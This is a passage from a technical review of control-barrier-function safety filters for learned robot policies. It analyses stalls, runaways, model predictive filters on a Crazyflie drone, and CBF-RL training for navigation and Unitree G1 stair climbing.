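A stall can also occur in an empty round room. In another of their examples, the policy would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter, but from some positions it swings outwards first. At the point (3, 3) on the wall, it proposes (9, 3), straight into the wall, and the stall there is stable. Because the room has no obstacle to go round, a different policy could avoid stalls completely.

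Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2021) had already found stable stalls in linear systems with a single convex obstacle. Their quadratic program also included a condition meant to bring the system to its goal. The filter relaxes that condition when it conflicts with safety, so adding it does not guarantee that the system will get there. According to Mestres and colleagues, designs of this type can even create stalls away from the boundary.

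### Robots that circle or run away

A robot can also keep moving without making progress. It may be caught in a *limit cycle*, a path that repeats forever while no neighbouring path does. Mestres and colleagues prove that a high enough barrier gain rules out limit cycles in the plane. In three dimensions, they give an example with a spherical obstacle where a limit cycle persists at every barrier gain. The example resembles the pillar with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, except that the unfiltered motion also swirls around the axis at 1 radian per second. The swirl turns what would be a ring of unstable stalls on the sphere into a loop that the robot travels every 6.3 seconds. This cycle is fragile, because a small push away from the axis frees the robot, while a push towards the axis sends it to a stable stall.

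The system can also run away while the filter does exactly what its designer asked. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study quantities that the barrier leaves out, which they call the *internal state*. In their simplest example, x₁ is a position that must not go negative, x₂ is its velocity, and the control input sets the acceleration. A third quantity follows

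dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

An unfiltered controller brings all three variables to their targets for both a = −1 and a = 1. With the filter, they still reach their targets when a = −1, but when a = 1, x₃ grows without limit while x₁ stays safe.

The filter's settings require x₂ ≥ −2x₁, so 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative. With a = 1, x₃ therefore grows at a rate of at least x₃ once it is positive, and at least doubles every 0.7 seconds. A less cautious filter might prevent this if it acted early enough. But the difference x₃ − x₁ changes at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. Once x₃ is larger than x₁, the loss comes from the safety requirement itself, because no controller can keep x₁ safe and also stop x₃ from growing.

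Control theorists call a system *minimum phase* if its internal state settles when the controlled quantity is held at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt this idea to barriers, which only have to keep h from going negative. Their condition is that some non-negative input to the barrier's dynamics can stabilise the internal state. For a linear system with one control input, this is possible only if the internal state settles by itself, which here means a < 0. When they added a second input that acts on x₃ directly, and required the filter to use it to steady x₃, the system with a = 1 stayed bounded.

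They found the same problem in a simulated cart with a pole that had to stay within 60° of upright. A plain filter kept the pole within its limit but let the cart drift away. A filter on a humanoid's arms could similarly upset the balance of the whole body. In a version with both a force on the cart and a torque on the pole, an extra condition on the cart's position and speed stopped the drift, and the pole still reached its target of 55°.

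For linear systems with one straight boundary, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives ways to detect unbounded trajectories and stalls without simulation. The system follows one matrix while the filter is inactive and another while it is active. If the second matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories grow without limit. If it has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues and no zero eigenvalue, the filter also creates a stall. In the three-variable example, the eigenvalues are −2, −3 and a, so a = 1 causes both problems. With a single control input, these two results don't depend on the policy's gains, the barrier gains or the weights in the quadratic program, so tuning them would not remove either problem.

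Where tuning does help, it often means raising the barrier gain. Choi and colleagues designed a controller to steady the cart using the force alone, with some drag. The cart still drifted with barrier gains of 2 but not with gains of 10. But their analysis puts no limit on the actuators, so a real machine may not be able to use such a high gain safely.

### Tuning the policy and the filter together

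A stall depends on both the policy and the filter, so a designer can tune them together. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) do this for a linear policy, u = −Kx. They optimise the gain matrix K, the barrier gain and the weights that set how heavily the filter penalises corrections in each direction.

The weights determine which allowed action is nearest. In the pillar example with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 4, halving the penalty on sideways corrections changes the growth rate near the axis from −1 to 6 − 4 = +2 per second. The robot then slides round the pillar with the same policy and barrier condition as before.

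Each training step simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points. The loss is the squared distance from the goal at the end of the run, plus 0.1 times the squared distance summed over the run. This sum keeps growing while a robot is stalled. The algorithm differentiates the loss through the filter's closed-form correction and adjusts all the parameters together.

Chen and colleagues also require the policy to reach the goal when no filter is present. A linear policy does so if some positive definite matrix P makes

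(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK)

negative definite, where A and B describe the system's dynamics. The distance measure xᵀPx then always shrinks. They rewrite this requirement as a set of scalar inequalities and use an update rule that provably keeps every step within them, if the steps are small enough. Training can therefore stop at any time and leave a policy that works without the filter. The guarantee doesn't extend to the filtered robot, for which only the loss discourages stalls.

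They tested the method on a robot that sets its velocity directly in the plane:

| Environment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Round room | Two stalls, one of them stable | No stalls observed |
| One round obstacle | A stable stall | Apparently one unstable stall |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three stable stalls and one unstable | Only unstable stalls |

After training, every simulated run reached the goal without a violation. No continuous policy can avoid the remaining stall in the second row. For the third environment, Chen and colleagues merged all the barriers into a smooth approximation of their minimum. This makes the correction easy to calculate and differentiate, but it shrinks the safe set somewhat because the approximation is never larger than the true minimum.

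### Which results apply to neural policies

Chen and colleagues' method covers only linear systems and policies, and they leave nonlinear ones to future work. The eigenvalue tests have the same restriction. The rule about odd numbers of stalls assumes that the unfiltered policy reaches the goal from every starting point, which designers can rarely prove for a neural network.

With a neural policy, as with a linear one, the filter can stop the robot at a boundary point only where the policy's proposed motion points straight into the obstacle. An engineer can search the boundary for such points before deployment, then push the robot sideways at each one in simulation to see whether it returns to that point. For a robot with dozens of state variables, though, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that there are no stalls.

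Some of the runaway results also apply to trained policies. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for certain linear systems and boundaries, every safe controller whose output varies smoothly enough with the state will let the system run away when it begins at some starting points. Common neural networks meet that smoothness condition, so replacing a linear policy with a network and training it for longer would not prevent the runaway.

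A network has more ways to avoid or escape a stall than a linear policy does. Mestres and colleagues construct a hooked obstacle that creates a stable stall for every linear policy that would otherwise reach the goal, but their argument doesn't rule out a nonlinear policy that avoids the stall. A policy with memory could also notice that the robot has stopped and try another direction. Random variation in the actions can move a robot off a saddle point, but it is rarely enough to move one 75 centimetres against a policy that keeps steering it back. If the filter and policy react to each other in discrete steps, the robot may chatter at the boundary instead of standing still.

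Reinforcement learning with the filter in the loop penalises stalls much as Chen and colleagues' loss does, because a stationary robot collects little reward. But the policy learns only about the stalls that its training filter causes. The policy with k₂ = 2.8 had a stable stall only with an added 20-centimetre margin, so training with a filter that lacked this margin would not have taught it to avoid the stall.

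## A Crazyflie drone: adding the filter after training or during it

The most direct way to measure mismatch loss is to train one policy with the filter and another without it, then run both under the same filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig did this in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) with a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, first in simulation and then in real flights. In simulation, adding the filter only after training lowered the drone's return by about 10%, and training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss. Training with only a penalty for breaking the limits, and no filter, recovered almost half.

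### A filter that plans ahead

Their filter doesn't use a barrier function. A *model predictive safety filter* checks a proposed action by searching for a safe plan that begins with it. The plan is a sequence of H actions. Every state it leads to must respect the limits, and the last one must lie in a *terminal set*, a region in which a simple, known controller can keep the drone safe forever. If such a plan exists, the proposed action passes. Otherwise, the filter solves

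minimise ‖u_prop − u₀‖² over all safe plans u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1}

and executes only the first action, u₀. At the next time step it plans again. A safe plan is always available, because the filter can reuse the rest of the previous plan and add one action from the terminal controller.

A designer therefore has to verify only the terminal set, which can be small, rather than a barrier function that covers every state. The filter's safe set is all the states from which it can find a plan. However, the filter has to solve a much larger optimisation problem at every step, 50 times a second in the simulated flights.

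### How model error widens the tube

The plan depends on a model of the drone, and the real drone will drift away from the predicted path. The filter surrounds that path with a *tube* that contains every state the drone might actually reach, and keeps the whole tube within the limits. Its tube comes from a method by Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*. Suppose the model is wrong by at most w̄ per step, and a feedback controller can shrink any deviation to a fraction ρ of its size in each step. After k steps, the radius of the tube is

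s_k = w̄ + ρw̄ + … + ρᵏ⁻¹w̄ = w̄(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

For example, let ρ be 0.9 and measure the error as a distance:

| Steps ahead | Tube radius, error of 1 cm per step | Tube radius, error of 2.5 cm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 5 | 4.1 cm | 10.2 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 16.3 cm |
| 20 | 8.8 cm | 22.0 cm |

If the drone must stay within 95 centimetres of the centre, its planned position 20 steps ahead can be at most 86 centimetres from it with the smaller error and 73 centimetres with the larger one. The tube is narrow at the start of the plan, so the drone may still fly close to the limit if it can turn back quickly enough.

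The radius also depends on how the designer predicts that errors will grow. With no feedback correction (ρ = 1), an error of 1 centimetre per step adds up to 20 centimetres after 20 steps. If the designer instead assumes that each deviation grows by 10% per step, the radius reaches 57 centimetres. Köhler and colleagues point out that the tubes in some competing methods can grow exponentially in this way.

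### Chattering and the filtering horizon

A filter that minimises only the current correction can cause chattering. The policy flies the drone towards a limit, the filter pushes it back, and at the next step the policy's proposed action is safe again, so the filter allows it. The drone then returns to the limit and the cycle repeats. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, an earlier paper by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), warns that this can also make the drone less safe. Engineers usually measure model error during smoother flight, so rapid switching may produce errors larger than the filter's bound.

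Their remedy is to minimise the next M corrections together:

minimise Σ 0.85ʲ ‖π(x_j) − u_j‖², for j = 0 to M − 1.

The filter simulates the policy π to predict which action it would propose in each future state x_j. The factor 0.85ʲ gives later corrections less weight because the predictions become less reliable. The *filtering horizon* M is separate from the planning horizon H. Raising M doesn't change the safety conditions, so the filter permits the same actions but chooses differently among them.

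In tests of the method, a conventional controller steered a Crazyflie back and forth along a line, beyond the drone's position and speed limits. Each filter was used for five flights of 497 steps. In the table, input variation measures how quickly the commands changed over the whole flight. It was 2.6 without a filter.

| Filtering horizon M | Input variation | Total correction | Steps corrected |
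|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3 | 2.96 | 76 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 2.89 | 81 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 2.51 | 175 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.03 | 194 |

With M = 10, the drone's swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6. The filter intervened in 39% of steps instead of 15%, but the total correction fell by almost a third because it acted earlier and more gently. The filter that intervened least often chattered most, so intervention rate alone is a misleading way to compare these filters.

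Penalising changes in the commands directly is simpler but did worse, leaving an input variation of 15.9 and correcting 299 steps. In simulation, it also altered rapid commands that were safe. The multi-step filter avoids this, but it must be able to query the policy, so it doesn't suit a drone with a human pilot. In a simulated task, with M = 2 it took 7% longer to solve than the one-step filter, and with M = 10 it took 60% longer.

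### Three changes to training

The filter can make a flight smoother, but it can't train the policy to stop flying at the limit. To do that, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the training in three ways.

The first change is to filter the actions during training and treat the filter as part of the environment. Oh and colleagues proved that this need not lower the best attainable return if the filter is permissive enough.

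The second is to penalise corrections. The reward becomes

r − η‖u_prop − u_exec‖²,

where η is the correction weight. The penalty separates the two proposals in the pillar example that the filter turned into the same action: with η = 1, (1.0, 0.5) costs 0.25 and (1.3, 0.9) costs 1. A policy can avoid the penalty without giving up any reward by proposing the executed action itself. Markgraf and colleagues note that earlier researchers often got better results from penalties that grow with the correction than from constant ones.

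Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this penalty can matter. They trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a barrier filter in the loop. Without the penalty, four of ten training runs never learned the task. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible proposals to a single action, and the learned value was almost the same for every proposal. With a small correction penalty, all four runs learned the task. With a penalty about three times as large, one of them learned it only partially.

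The third change is to start every training run from a state that the filter can certify as safe. Being within the limits isn't enough, because a drone 5 centimetres from its position limit and flying towards it at 2 m/s can't stop in time. A *safe reset* draws random starting states until the filter can find a plan from one.

### The simulated figure-eight

In the main simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a three-dimensional figure-eight. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so no safe policy could follow the path all the way to its ends. At each of 250 steps, the drone received a reward of exp(−2d²), where d is its distance in metres from the moving target point, so tracking the target exactly would score 250.

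Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each type of policy five times with different random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states. They compared policies trained with all three changes against policies trained with none, some of which had a fixed penalty for each step outside the limits. The table leaves out the smallest penalty of each kind.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input variation with filter | Training steps in violation |
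|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, η = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, η = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, η = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the filter running, no policy broke a limit in the tests. The paper reports that the three changes raised return by up to 7.3% over training with no filter or penalty, and by up to 2.0% over the best penalised policy, though the averages in its table give 6.9% and 1.8%. The average return was 200.2 with no filter or penalty, 210.3 for the best penalised policy and 214.1 with the three changes, which correspond to constant distances from the target of 33, 29 and 28 centimetres. A 1-centimetre advantage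 over the best penalised policy is small for an experiment with five seeds, especially as returns varied by about 14 points from run to run.

The paper also reports that input variation fell by up to 75%, but its table shows a 54% reduction at η = 1, the setting with the highest return. Flight was smoothest at η = 100, but the return was only 1% higher than with no filter or penalty in training. In theory, the penalty doesn't change the best attainable return. But the algorithm tries random variations of each action during training, and the filter corrects some of them near a limit, so a heavy penalty probably teaches the policy to stay farther from the limit than it needs to.

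The clearest benefit came during training, when violations fell from 82.8% of steps to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the filter could exceed a limit slightly, with a penalty, when it found no other plan. The reduction would matter most when training on a real drone.

Policies trained with filtered actions and safe resets also needed 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training to pass a return of 200. But training with all three changes took about five times as long per step, so reaching that return probably took more computing time overall. On a slower simulator that also ran the drone's internal software, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

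The table compares training with all three changes to training with none, so it doesn't separate their effects. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies with every combination. Correction penalties and safe resets each raised the return, while filtering the actions nearly eliminated violations during training. All three changes together gave the highest return. But every test started from the kind of state that safe resets select, which may have favoured the policies trained with them. The comparison also lacks a strong constrained-learning method, because Constrained Policy Optimization failed to learn the task.

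### Testing the same policies without the filter

The policy trained with no filter or penalty scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 with the filter, a drop of 21.9 points. Part of this drop is reward the unfiltered drone earned by flying outside the limits, which doesn't count as a loss as defined earlier. Another policy scored 214.1 under the same filter, so about 14 of the 21.9 points are mismatch loss. The other 8 could come from restriction loss, reward from unsafe flying, or training that didn't find the best policy. For the policy trained with a violation penalty of 0.1, the same calculation gives a mismatch loss of about 4 points.

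Removing the filter from the policy trained with η = 1 cut its return from 214.1 to 31.2. The policy had come to rely on the filter to correct its proposed actions. With η = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the drone still broke limits without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter, whereas Yang and colleagues design their training so that they can remove it.

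### Real flights

For the real Crazyflie, the researchers trained the policies in a simulator with noise and *domain randomization*, which varies the simulated dynamics so that the policy learns to tolerate errors. The drone flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The researchers tested each type of policy in five flights with the filter.

| Training | Return | Input variation | Training steps in violation |
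|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All three changes, η = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All three changes, η = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All three changes, η = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

The best policy trained with the filter scored 20% more than the policy trained with no filter or penalty, but only about 1.5% more than the penalised policy. The penalised policy also flew more smoothly than all three policies trained with the filter, and it had a higher return than the one trained with η = 10. The real flights tested only one violation penalty, so a better choice might have closed the remaining gap.

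The filter used in training differed from the one used in flight. The training filter's model came from simulated data, while the flight filter's came from real data. In both this experiment and the simulated figure-eight, the filtering horizon was 1 in training and 2 in the tests. Some mismatch may therefore have remained even for the policies trained with the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that training with the filter helped more in real flight than in simulation because the filter was more conservative in real flight, which made the filtered drone behave less like the unfiltered one. The filter's assumed model error was 0.0515 per step in real flight and 0.0205 in simulation. At the same ρ, the tube would be 2.5 times as wide in real flight after the same number of steps.

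The suggestion is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because the path, limits and commands all differed between simulation and flight. The error bounds are also hard to compare. Each combines position, speed and angle errors in a single number, with twelve state variables in simulation and six in flight. A step lasted 0.02 seconds in simulation and 0.04 in flight, so per second the flight bound is only about 26% larger. The result also depends on which policy serves as the baseline. Compared with a baseline that had a violation penalty of 1, the best policy trained with the filter gained 7.5% in simulation and 1.4% in flight, where the filter was more conservative.

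The flight filter could have been even more conservative. The largest model error in the data was 0.1267, but the researchers treated the extreme values as outliers and used the mean plus three standard deviations. Covering every recorded error would have widened the tube by another factor of about 2.5. The narrower tube left the drone more room to fly, but its guarantee doesn't cover the largest errors they measured.

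### When a filter added later costs little

In other quadrotor experiments, adding the filter after training barely reduced performance. Kushwaha and Biron added barrier filters to trained policies and adjusted the safety margin until each policy passed a statistical safety test. Among the policies that passed, those trained without any safety penalty had an average return of 219 both before and after the filter was added. But these tasks rarely brought the drone near a limit that the filter enforced. Kushwaha and Biron had shrunk the three-dimensional figure-eight to 70% of its size to keep it within the speed limit, and on that task the filter enforced only the minimum altitude. Even the policies trained with the filter came close to one of its limits in at most 3% of steps. By contrast, the path that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used left the permitted region on every lap.

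The result was very different for two simulated running robots with a speed limit. Adding the filter after training cut their average return from 7,267 to 543. Most of the lost return was reward for exceeding the limit, which the unfiltered robots did on about 90% or more of steps. Policies trained with the filter averaged about 1,100 once their margins were wide enough to pass the same test. The gap of roughly 550 points is only a rough estimate of the mismatch loss, because the two groups had different margins, but it is small compared with the total drop of more than 6,700.

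## Navigation and stair climbing with CBF-RL: training with a barrier and removing the filter

If a policy proposes only actions that its filter would pass, the filter never intervenes and an engineer could remove it. Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to train such policies. They wanted to avoid the conservative behaviour of policies that have no information about their barrier. They also had practical reasons to remove the filter, since a humanoid has little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of its own state. Like the drone training in the previous section, CBF-RL combines a filter with a penalty on corrections, but its filter runs only in simulation.

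### One training step

In the navigation version, the robot sets its velocity directly, and its barrier function h is the clearance to the nearest obstacle or wall. At each simulated step, the filter applies its closed-form correction to the proposed velocity, the simulator moves the robot at the executed velocity, and the learning algorithm receives the task reward plus a barrier reward:

r_cbf = min(a·u_prop − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_prop − u_exec‖²/σ²) − 1.

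The first term is how much the proposal violates the barrier condition. The rest penalizes the filter's correction, and this penalty is zero when the filter changes nothing and never exceeds 1.

In the pillar example, the policy proposed (1.0, 0.5) and the filter executed (0.7, 0.1). The proposal violated the condition by 0.5 m/s, and the correction was also 0.5 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the barrier reward is −0.5 + e⁻¹ − 1 = −1.13. The violation and the correction are always equal in this task, because moving a metre directly away from an obstacle adds a metre of clearance. The correction penalty therefore adds no new information, but for moderate violations it makes the total penalty rise up to 2.7 times as steeply as the violation penalty alone.

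Yang and colleagues multiply the barrier reward by 100 in the navigation task, so this one proposal lowers the robot's reward by 113 points. Driving straight at the goal at top speed adds 20 points per step, and a collision subtracts 1. The robot therefore loses far more by proposing a dangerous shortcut than it could gain by taking it, and nearly all the incentive to be safe comes from the barrier reward rather than the collision penalty.

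The closed-form correction assumes continuous time, while a simulator moves the robot in steps of length Δt. Within a step, the filter in effect treats the boundary as straight. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a filtered robot that stays within some bounded region, the clearance after k steps satisfies

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏh₀ − μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error this approximation makes in one step. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s along the inside of a round wall with a radius of 2 metres, and α is 0.5 per second. Each straight step takes it slightly outwards. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the error is 2.5 millimetres per step, and the robot can end up 5 centimetres past the boundary. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the overshoot is at most 5 millimetres. The proof covers velocities that have gone through the filter, so it applies to training but not to the policy that Yang and colleagues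 deploy without one.

The closed form also handles only one barrier condition at a time, so the filter considers only the nearest obstacle or wall. A general solver for several conditions would be too slow because training runs 4,096 simulated worlds in parallel. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) presents a faster explicit solution and uses it to run CBF-RL with several barriers at once.

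### Success with the filter on and off

Yang and colleagues trained four navigation policies: one with both the filter and the barrier reward, one with only the filter, one with only the barrier reward, and a nominal policy with neither. They placed the start, goal and obstacles at random, always with a safe start, and tested the policies in more than 1,000 layouts. They tested the two policies trained with the filter both with and without it.

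| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither (nominal) | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward raised its failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 layouts. Performance dropped far more for the policy trained with the filter alone, which did worse than the nominal policy once the filter was removed. It had never needed to avoid obstacles in training because the filter did that. With the filter on, the two policies performed equally well. The barrier reward therefore makes the filter removable, but these results show no disadvantage to keeping a filter that matches the one used in training.

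They also show little benefit from filtering actions during training if the filter will later be removed. The policies trained with and without the filter scored 92.7% and 91.9%, a gap smaller than the chance variation in 1,000 random layouts. However, Yang and colleagues report that both policies trained with the filter improved faster and stayed safe throughout training.

The training filter may matter more when the dynamics are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with domain randomization, adding random noise to the robot's velocity with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. The policy trained with both parts scored 99.0% with the filter kept on after training and 91.7% with it removed, while the reward-only policy fell to 87.6%. The 4-point gap between 91.7% and 87.6% is too large to be explained by the choice of layouts, but the researchers report only one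 success rate per method, so part of the gap could come from chance variation in training.

Other researchers have kept the filter. *BarrierFormer* (2026), which uses CBF-RL as a baseline, leaves its closed-form filter running after training. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) also trains with a filter and a penalty, and presents the penalty as a way to make the policy drive more safely when the filter is off and need fewer interventions when it is on.

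### Withdrawing the filter during training

An earlier experiment with a wheeled robot showed how heavily a policy can depend on its training filter. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) put the robot in a square arena 1.5 metres wide with one round obstacle. The robot drove at a fixed speed and the policy chose how sharply to turn, while the filter could also slow the robot down near the obstacle. A policy trained with the filter learned to reach the goal, but when the researchers switched the filter off, the robot drove straight through the obstacle's position, both in simulation and in the real arena. This happened because the filter had always steered the robot round the obstacle in training, so the network's value estimates were high inside the obstacle whenever the robot faced the goal.

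They fixed this by withdrawing the filter gradually. Near the obstacle, the robot executed a weighted average of the policy's action and the filter's, and the filter's weight fell to zero over 5 million training steps. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later, as the protection weakened, to avoid the obstacle. By the end it earned the maximum reward without the filter. This removes the mismatch because the last part of training matches the conditions of deployment. But the robot collides during training, which is acceptable in simulation but would defeat the purpose of a filter on a real machine.

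In Guerrier and colleagues' experiment, a robot trained with a barrier penalty but no filter learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, whereas the reward-only policy in the CBF-RL experiment succeeded in 91.9% of layouts. The task rewards probably explain the difference. Guerrier and colleagues rewarded the robot only when it reached the goal and kept deducting points for as long as it stayed inside the obstacle. Yang and colleagues rewarded every step towards the goal, so their policy could learn from those rewards long before it first arrived.

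### Adding the filter to a policy that never met it

Yang and colleagues say that a policy trained without the barrier behaves conservatively under a filter, but their CBF-RL experiment never ran the nominal policy with the filter on. Kim ran this comparison in the simulated-crowd study whose unfiltered collision rates appeared earlier.

Kim's robot also sets its velocity directly, but it moves among 10 to 20 moving obstacles and receives a new command every tenth of a second. Kim trained a base policy and a second policy with a barrier reward modelled on CBF-RL, then tested both with and without the same barrier filter. Each combination ran for 500 episodes at each crowd size. These are the success rates with 20 obstacles:

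| Training | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 80.6% | 89.2% |
| With barrier reward | 84.4% | 90.2% |

The filter raised the base policy's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, although the policy had been trained without it. Under the same filter, the policy trained with the barrier reward did only 1 point better, a difference of five episodes in 500 that could easily be chance. The gap should have been wider if training without the barrier had seriously lowered the base policy's success under the filter. Any loss of success that came from this mismatch, and that the barrier reward could remove, was therefore small in this task.

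This tests the claim only partially. Kim's second policy trained with the barrier reward but without the filter in the loop, so it corresponds to Yang and colleagues' reward-only policy, not their full method. Success rates also don't measure time, so a robot that hesitates at every obstacle but still arrives counts the same as one that drives through smoothly. Such hesitation is what people usually mean by conservative behaviour.

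Kim instead concludes from the results that a barrier reward influences a policy but does not constrain it. Collisions also occurred with the filter, in 10.8% of episodes for the base policy and 9.8% for the other. Kim points out that the robot's speed limit can make it impossible to satisfy the conditions for several obstacles at once, and that the filter acts only at intervals. An obstacle approaching at 1 m/s moves 10 centimetres between commands.

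### Why the navigation test is an easy one

Kim's second objection applies to many demonstrations of safe control. A robot that sets its velocity directly is *passively safe* among fixed obstacles, meaning that a command of zero keeps it safe. This is why even Kim's naive rule was enough for it. The navigation task in the CBF-RL experiment and the accompanying theorem both use this kind of robot.

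A walking humanoid is not passively safe, because it has momentum and would fall if its joints froze mid-stride. The unfiltered policy's 92.7% success rate is therefore weak evidence about machines that can't stop at once, and the humanoid tests have to be judged on their own results.

The navigation task is also easy for the filter, because refusing an action and standing still is always safe. The 6-point advantage of keeping the filter might be smaller on a humanoid, where the filter's simplified model of the robot can cause a correction that upsets the robot's balance.

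### Random disturbances in place of a robust margin

Yang and colleagues consider robust and adaptive barriers too complex and computationally heavy for a humanoid. They instead propose randomizing the dynamics during training so that the policy learns how much room to leave.

A robust margin against the navigation noise in CBF-RL could be much wider than necessary. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. A robust barrier that covers three standard deviations must allow for 0.6 m/s, and with a gain of 1 per second it keeps the robot 60 centimetres from every obstacle. But if the simulator draws new noise every hundredth of a second, pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel out, and over a second they typically move the robot only 2 centimetres. A policy trained in this noise can learn to pass much closer than 60 centimetres and rarely hit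 anything.

Like the corridor robot's policy earlier, this policy would still be unprepared for a sloping floor. A steady drift of 0.2 m/s moves the robot 20 centimetres in a second, ten times as far as the noise usually does. Designers can also randomize lasting conditions, such as the slope or the robot's mass, but they have to think of each one before training.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a filter is hard to run with noisy sensors, since it calculates its correction from an estimated position. If the estimate puts a pillar 10 centimetres too far away, the filter lets the robot come 10 centimetres too close, and the guarantee no longer holds. Filters do have this weakness, but removing the filter doesn't remove the error, because the policy relies on the same sensors. The policy may have learned from noisy training data to leave extra room or to average several readings. A designer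 can also make the filter leave extra room, but this increases the restriction loss.

Without a filter, the designer has no guarantee that holds for every disturbance within a known bound, only a success rate that applies to conditions like those in the test. The navigation results support dropping the robust margin more than dropping the filter. The filter in that experiment had no margin for disturbances, yet the policy trained in noise reached the goal in 99.0% of layouts with it, compared with 91.7% without it.

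### The G1 on the obstacle course and the stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them from simulation to the real robot without further training. The policy controls the 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier function is the clearance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as upright cylinders. An operator may command the robot to walk straight into an obstacle, and the policy has to change the robot's velocity by itself.

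On stairs, the robot's usual accident is catching its toe on the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The barrier function is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and a vertical plane at that riser, so the barrier condition limits how fast the foot may approach the plane. With a gain of 5 per second, for example, a foot 10 centimetres away could move towards it at up to 0.5 m/s. In training, the network that estimates the value of each state also receives a map of the ground's height, but the policy does not. The real robot therefore climbs without seeing the steps and judges their height and depth from the movement of its own body.

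The G1 walked round the obstacles, which it located with a depth camera, even when the command would have led to a collision. It then climbed stairs built from wooden pallets, with 14-centimetre risers. Outdoors it climbed two concrete staircases with slightly different dimensions and surfaces. The hardest test was an indoor staircase with 30-centimetre risers, about twice as high as the others. The robot went up and down this staircase with the CBF-RL policy, but clipped the riser and stumbled with a policy trained without the CBF changes.

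These runs show that a policy can apply what it learned under a barrier to a complicated real machine with no filter running. Yang and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates, so the runs don't establish how often the policy fails. Even ten runs without a fall would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A robot that failed in 7.3% of attempts, as the unfiltered navigation policy did, would still get through ten runs without a failure almost half the time.

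For stair climbing, Yang and colleagues not only added the barrier terms but also tied the reward for lifting the foot to the height of the next stair and penalized forces on the swinging foot. Both of these other changes should reduce stumbling by themselves, so if the comparison policy trained without them, the barrier may explain only part of the improvement. The G1 also didn't perform either task with a runtime filter, so the tests don't show whether a filter would have made it slower or more hesitant.

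### HULK: a balance barrier for carrying heavy loads

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to a different danger, falling over under a heavy load. The project trained a G1 to carry objects and to push and pull carts. The work comes mainly from Amazon, but Aaron Ames co-authored both projects, so it isn't an independent replication.

The barrier uses the *capture point*, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to support itself to come to rest. In a simple model of balance, its distance ahead of the centre of mass is the robot's speed divided by √(g/z), where g is gravitational acceleration and z is the height of the centre of mass. At 0.5 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.7 metres high, the capture point is 13 centimetres ahead. Dang and colleagues shift it to account for the load and compare it with the area under the robot's feet, including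 the places where the next steps should land. The barrier function falls as the capture point moves farther outside this area and reaches zero at a set distance.

During training, a filter corrects the joint positions that the policy commands, and the barrier reward has the same form as in CBF-RL. The correction is limited to 30% of the commanded movement. If the policy commands a movement of 0.2 radians and meeting the barrier condition requires a correction of 0.1, the filter applies only 0.06. The filter therefore moves the robot towards balance without enforcing the condition, and Dang and colleagues state that neither the training filter nor the unfiltered policy has the usual barrier guarantee.

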